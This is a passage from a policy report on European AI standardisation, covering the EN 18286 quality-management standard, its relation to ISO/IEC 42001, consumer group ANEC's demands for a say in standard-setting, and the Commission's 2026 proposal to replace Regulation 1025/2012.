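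For the customers, the better sensor would mean 50 fewer people lying on the floor without help. Under the European definition, those missed falls count as harm whatever they cost the company. A camera in the bathroom could also interfere with privacy, even if nobody complained. Under the draft, providers are to consider how many people a problem affects, whether the damage is reversible and whether the people affected are especially at risk. This does not automatically oblige the maker to buy the sensor, but the maker cannot dismiss the missed falls as a minor business expense.

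The two standards partly overlap. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, and in May 2025 ISO and IEC published a separate standard on how to do so. The European draft also covers risks to the management system, such as a shortage of competent staff, though a note cautions against confusing these with the risks of the product. The standards differ more in their aims, because an organisation largely sets its own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the European draft defines quality as meeting the law's requirements.

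JTC 21's draft adapts several clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, including those on top management's duties and quality objectives, and copies one on record-keeping word for word. This is a sensible compromise between the trade argument and ANEC's, because a company that already follows the international standard can reuse part of its work.

JTC 21 approved the EN 18286 project in October 2024, according to adamleonsmith's timeline in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The public enquiry ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and the Formal Vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Providers who follow it now have a presumption of conformity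 with the parts of Article 17 it covers.

In the enquiry draft, the presumption for risk management applies only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the Act. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for such systems but had not published it by October 2026. The maker of the fall detector therefore has a finished standard for its procedures, but not yet one for judging the danger of a missed fall.

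### What the refusal proves

The safeguards worked in this case. The Commission noticed that a popular international standard did not fit the law, declined to rely on it, and got a European one instead. ANEC was right that a standard written for the whole world can rest on a different idea of what needs protecting. But there is no sign that technology companies or authoritarian governments introduced that idea. ISO uses the same definition of risk in its common template for management standards, including those on subjects such as environmental management.

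The mismatch was also easy to catch because it appeared in a basic definition. The Commission says it has followed JTC 21 much more closely than it follows most committees. Officials would find it harder to spot a questionable choice about which events to log, or which errors to count when testing language software, and those are the two subjects on which the AI Act's supporting standards come from international bodies. ANEC's request for a seat at the drafting stage is most persuasive for such technical details, since a later review may miss them.

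ISO/IEC 42001 may still become a European standard, although the Commission rejected it for Article 17. In May 2025 JTC 21 agreed to hold a ballot on adopting it directly. If adopted, it would carry the "EN" prefix but give no presumption of conformity with Article 17. The maker of a fall detector could then truthfully advertise that it meets a European standard for managing AI, and few customers would know that the Commission had rejected that standard.

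## ANEC's response to the 2022 EU Standardisation Strategy and its proposed reforms

In February 2022 the European Commission presented a Standardisation Strategy and an amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 to limit foreign influence over the standards that support EU law. The Commission wrote in the press release for both, *New approach to enable global leadership of EU standards* (2022), that "European players" must decide on such standards. It also called on the European standards organisations to modernise their governance. It promised a peer review among member states and national standards bodies on including civil society and small firms, and an evaluation of the whole Regulation.

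ANEC had commented on the plans six months earlier in its *Roadmap for the Standardisation Strategy* (2021), where it supported a high-level group in which the Commission and other parties could discuss standardisation. The Strategy created this group as the High-Level Forum, in which Giovannini is now a sherpa. ANEC also said that governments were obliged to give consumer groups the political and financial support they need to take part at national level. The peer review dealt with the same problem by comparing practices, which does not fund consumer groups' participation.

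### Which votes changed

Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on the amendment on 12 October 2022, according to EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022). The amendment, Regulation 2022/2480, has applied since 9 July 2023. Only national standards bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may now decide whether to accept a Commission request, start the projects it requires and adopt the finished standards.

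In CEN and CENELEC, this leaves 29 of the 34 member countries with a vote on requested standards. The other five are the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey, Serbia and North Macedonia. The American and Chinese standards bodies are not members, so they already had no vote. The amendment changed more at ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, where companies themselves can be members, but the Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC.

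The amendment therefore addresses the complaint about foreign votes but not the one about foreign companies. An American company with an office in Paris can still put an engineer on the French AI committee. That engineer can help form the French position and draft text in JTC 21, although the vote is still French. Barring such engineers would be hard to justify, since many live and work in Europe. The larger problem is the imbalance between companies and consumers, and the amendment gave consumers neither votes nor money.

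### What the four organisations asked for

The Strategy gave the standards organisations until the end of 2022 to propose governance reforms. The four Annex III organisations, ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS, responded with a joint list of demands, *Proposal of the Annex III*. It is undated but cites a German standard of December 2022. It distinguishes "openness", being allowed to take part, from "inclusiveness", being able to take part effectively.

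Most of the demands concern national standards bodies. The four want consumer groups, unions and small firms to be able to join the work free or at a reduced rate, without becoming members. Before starting a project, a national body should have to look for such groups with an interest in it. The four also want hybrid meetings, translations of drafts at the public enquiry stage and a chance for commenters to defend their comments in the national mirror committee. CEN and CENELEC already check whether national bodies meet their membership conditions. The four want that check to cover the balance of mirror committees, and want to take part in it.

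Some countries already support consumer and trade union participation in standard-setting. The German and British standards bodies have long had consumer councils. In Germany, the labour ministry and the accident insurers also fund KAN, a commission on occupational safety and standardisation that enables trade unions to take part at every level. But ANEC wrote in 2021 that consumer organisations could make systematic contributions in only a small minority of countries. It had proposed a joint action to improve this, but few governments joined.

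The demand for dedicated national budgets matters more than the one for lower fees, because even free entry would not do much by itself. Civil society makes up 4% of the French AI committee. If the committee had 100 members and eight more people from civil society joined, the share would rise to 12 out of 108, or 11%, and somebody would still have to pay the eight for their time.

ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards (SBS) want "associate membership" in CEN and CENELEC, a status that ANEC and ECOS once had in CEN, and the right to chair technical committees or run their secretariats. They also ask that SBS be allowed to submit formal Opinions, as the other three already can, and that CEN and CENELEC pass all Opinions and appeals to the Commission as soon as possible. Passing on objections takes almost no effort and could be quite valuable, because the Commission decides whether to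 cite a standard and its reviewers would know from an ANEC objection where to look.

The four organisations also want the right to appeal against standards they did not work on. They say they cannot always spot relevant work early with the resources they have, and that they would use this right only as a last resort, against a standard that posed significant risks. Engineers who have spent years negotiating a text may well resent a challenge from someone who never came to a meeting, but a late appeal seems better than a dangerous standard, provided that the threshold for appeals is high.

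The remaining demands include regular progress reports, mandatory training for committee officers, and a guaranteed place in international work that leads to European standards. The four also want CEN and CENELEC to rule out standards on subjects such as ethical values and fundamental rights.

In January 2022, CEN and CENELEC gave the four organisations access to "normative references", the other standards that a draft tells readers to follow. Without these, it can be impossible to know what the draft requires. CEN and CENELEC also introduced a mandatory checklist for harmonised standards, though the four organisations complained that it was not mandatory for texts that start at ISO or IEC.

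ANEC's demands do not include a vote, even though in 2021 the organisation called it "extremely doubtful" that national delegation would ever give consumers a sufficient voice. It concluded that the EU must keep funding organisations like ANEC. That is reasonable, but without a vote ANEC could still lose every argument in JTC 21, even if CEN and CENELEC accepted all its demands.

### Why ANEC came to want a new law

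In an August 2021 paper, ANEC saw no need to revise Regulation 1025/2012 and asked for better implementation, especially by member states. By January 2024 it had changed its mind and, with BEUC, proposed amending the Regulation and renaming it the "Standardisation Governance Act". Neither the 2021 paper nor the joint paper lists Giovannini as its contact, so both are evidence of ANEC's position rather than hers.

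ANEC had already said in 2021 that standardisation requests should not delegate political decisions. Its account of industry's role changed more. In 2021 it wrote that the phrase "standards made by industry, for industry" no longer held true, but in 2024 BEUC and ANEC described the drafting of harmonised standards as "first and foremost a discussion among businesses". The change was only partial, because the 2021 paper also said that industry was almost the only influence on national positions in most countries.

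The AI Act seems to have been the main reason for the change. BEUC and ANEC complained that the draft Act required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret the results, without saying what was sufficient. Regulation 1025/2012 says legal requirements should be precise enough that standards bodies do not misinterpret them, but only in a recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose. BEUC and ANEC wanted to make this a binding rule. They also argued that the Regulation did not reflect the *James Elliott* judgment, and that after more than ten years its duty to encourage participation had not produced a balanced system.

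They drew on *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*, a July 2023 study they had commissioned from the legal scholar Hans Micklitz. They cited it for the claim that the EU's product-law approach sometimes gives consumers less protection than they expect, and for details about the outside consultants who assess draft standards. A private consultancy hires these consultants, who are usually technical experts. Since the sponsors already had a position on the subject, the study is better read as a fuller statement of their case than as independent confirmation.

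BEUC and ANEC propose two main checks. Before the Commission proposes a law that relies on standards, its existing Regulatory Scrutiny Board would assess whether the law is specific enough. Once the standards bodies have written a draft, a new Standardisation Scrutiny Board would assess it in place of the consultants. This board would include experts in law, accessibility and social questions as well as engineers, and would publish its assessments. It could also object if one company had too much influence over the drafting.

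This last power would avoid the Commission's objection to applying its expert-group rules to JTC 21, that the rules' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude AI companies. A scrutiny board would let the companies stay and judge their influence afterwards. However, the board would need a workable test of excessive influence. A company may have written most of a standard because nobody else offered a text, and rejecting a good standard on those grounds would only cause delay.

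As evidence that the present system is failing, BEUC and ANEC say that the consultants judged less than a third of draft harmonised standards positively. But the 27.58% in the Commission report they cite is the share of assessments that were positive, not the share of standards. If every draft failed twice and passed on the third attempt, only 33% of assessments would be positive, even though every standard eventually complied. The figure does show that drafts often conflict with the law when they reach a consultant. It also shows that the consultants catch many problems, which is a reason to keep some check of this kind.

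The proposed ban would stop harmonised standards from defining or interpreting ethical values or the rights in the EU Charter. Standards bodies could then no longer choose a measure of fairness, and if legislators did not choose one either, each company would choose its own until a court corrected it. The ban therefore works only if Parliament and Council write much more detailed laws, as BEUC and ANEC want, or if some other public body fills the gaps.

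### Letting the Commission write the rules

The obvious candidate is the Commission, which could adopt common specifications. According to the European Parliament, a separate proposal on product law would let it do so where no harmonised standard exists, where no standards organisation has accepted its request, or where the standards arrive late or do not meet the request.

This would put a public authority in charge of the text, which addresses the complaint about regulation by private bodies better than any reform of CEN and CENELEC could. But it would not necessarily give consumers more influence. ANEC's right to sit in working groups is part of the European standards system and would not automatically extend to a text that officials write. The Commission would also need engineers, and many of those who know the systems best work for the companies.

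Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) raised other concerns in its policy brief *Common Specifications*. It warned that extending the use of common specifications before the EU reformed its standardisation law could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also wanted the EU to settle the copyright questions so that the specifications would be accessible and compatible with international standards.

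A twin-track system would be a compromise in which the Commission would chair the drafting of standards for digital laws, while the present arrangements would continue for products such as toys and machinery. A neutral chair could stop a well-staffed company from wearing down the other participants, and would know early if a draft was departing from the law. But the Commission would be helping to write standards that it must later assess. The two tracks would also be hard to keep separate, since a toy may contain AI.

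BEUC and ANEC make the milder request that Commission officials attend the meetings where experts draft harmonised standards, and that national authorities take part in the mirror committees. Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, know how companies exploit loopholes. For AI, Commission officials already observe JTC 21 by choice, so requiring their attendance would mainly make this practice permanent and extend it to other fields.

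### The 2026 proposal to replace the Regulation

On 6 October 2026, the Commission announced plans for new rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). They would replace Regulation 1025/2012 entirely. Speed was a major motive. The German commission KAN reports in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that the European Commission counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, also mentions uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and the old law's poor fit with software.

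EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the main measures. ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by a Greek open-source organisation, also lists a duty to publish who takes part in standard-setting. The measures meet some of ANEC's earlier demands but not others.

| ANEC's earlier demand | The Commission's 2026 proposal |
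|---|---|
| Free access to harmonised standards | Free access through dedicated repositories |
| Effective participation, especially at national level | Stronger duties on European and national bodies to ensure it for civil society, small firms, academia and public authorities |
| A check on whether drafting is balanced | A published list of the stakeholders involved in each standard |
| Enough time to build consensus | Clearer deadlines, with average development time falling from six years to four |
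| No use of standards written without effective consumer participation | Greater use of outside specifications, under conditions and safeguards |
| A ban on harmonised standards that define rights or ethical values | Not among the main measures that EUbusiness reports |

The published list could matter most for the dispute over who writes the AI standards. If it gives each expert's employer, nobody will have to search LinkedIn or rely on a questionnaire, and the European Ombudsman will have much of the transparency she asked for in November. It will add little if it names only the national body that appointed each expert. Even a list of employers would not show who consultants work for unless they also had to name their clients.

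The proposal conflicts most clearly with ANEC's views on speed. In 2021 ANEC said CEN usually took 24 to 30 months to produce a European standard, down from about 96 in the late 1980s, and questioned the need to go any faster. The Commission's average is much longer, at six years, perhaps because the two figures cover different stages or kinds of standards. ANEC worried that under-represented groups suffer first when time is short, because they have fewer people to read the drafts. Strict deadlines could make the new participation duties harder to fulfil.

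The Commission would also let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, which carries a similar risk. Many important software standards come from such groups, so their involvement could bring in expertise that CEN and CENELEC lack. But ANEC complained in 2021 that the process for developing outside specifications was often not transparent and did not help consumers to take part. The risk depends largely on whether the promised safeguards include a place for consumers during drafting.

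In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from October, Small Business Standards and two other business associations welcomed that the proposal broadly keeps the present framework for inclusiveness, but feared that it would confine their representatives to standards that support EU legislation. A similar limit on ANEC would not affect its work on the AI Act's harmonised standards. It could affect its work on standards that no EU law relies on, including many for services, an area ANEC considers neglected, and perhaps a European version of ISO/IEC 42001.

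The same associations warned that free access to standards will create new costs, which should not be covered by cutting support for small firms' experts. BEUC and ANEC had anticipated that free access would reduce the sales income that would let national standards bodies waive fees for consumer groups, and suggested a common fund through which industry would indirectly pay for civil society to take part. Without such a source, two of ANEC's own demands will depend on the same money. The business associations followed up on 3 December with SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the Commission's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

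Parliament and Council now have to examine the proposal, and any new law will probably come too late for the first AI standards. The 2022 amendment, though short, took 17 months from the Commission's proposal to the day it applied. At the same pace, the new regulation would apply from March 2028, three months after the AI Act's rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. JTC 21 is therefore likely to finish most of its current work under the old rules, and consumer groups would first benefit from the new ones when the committee revises its standards.
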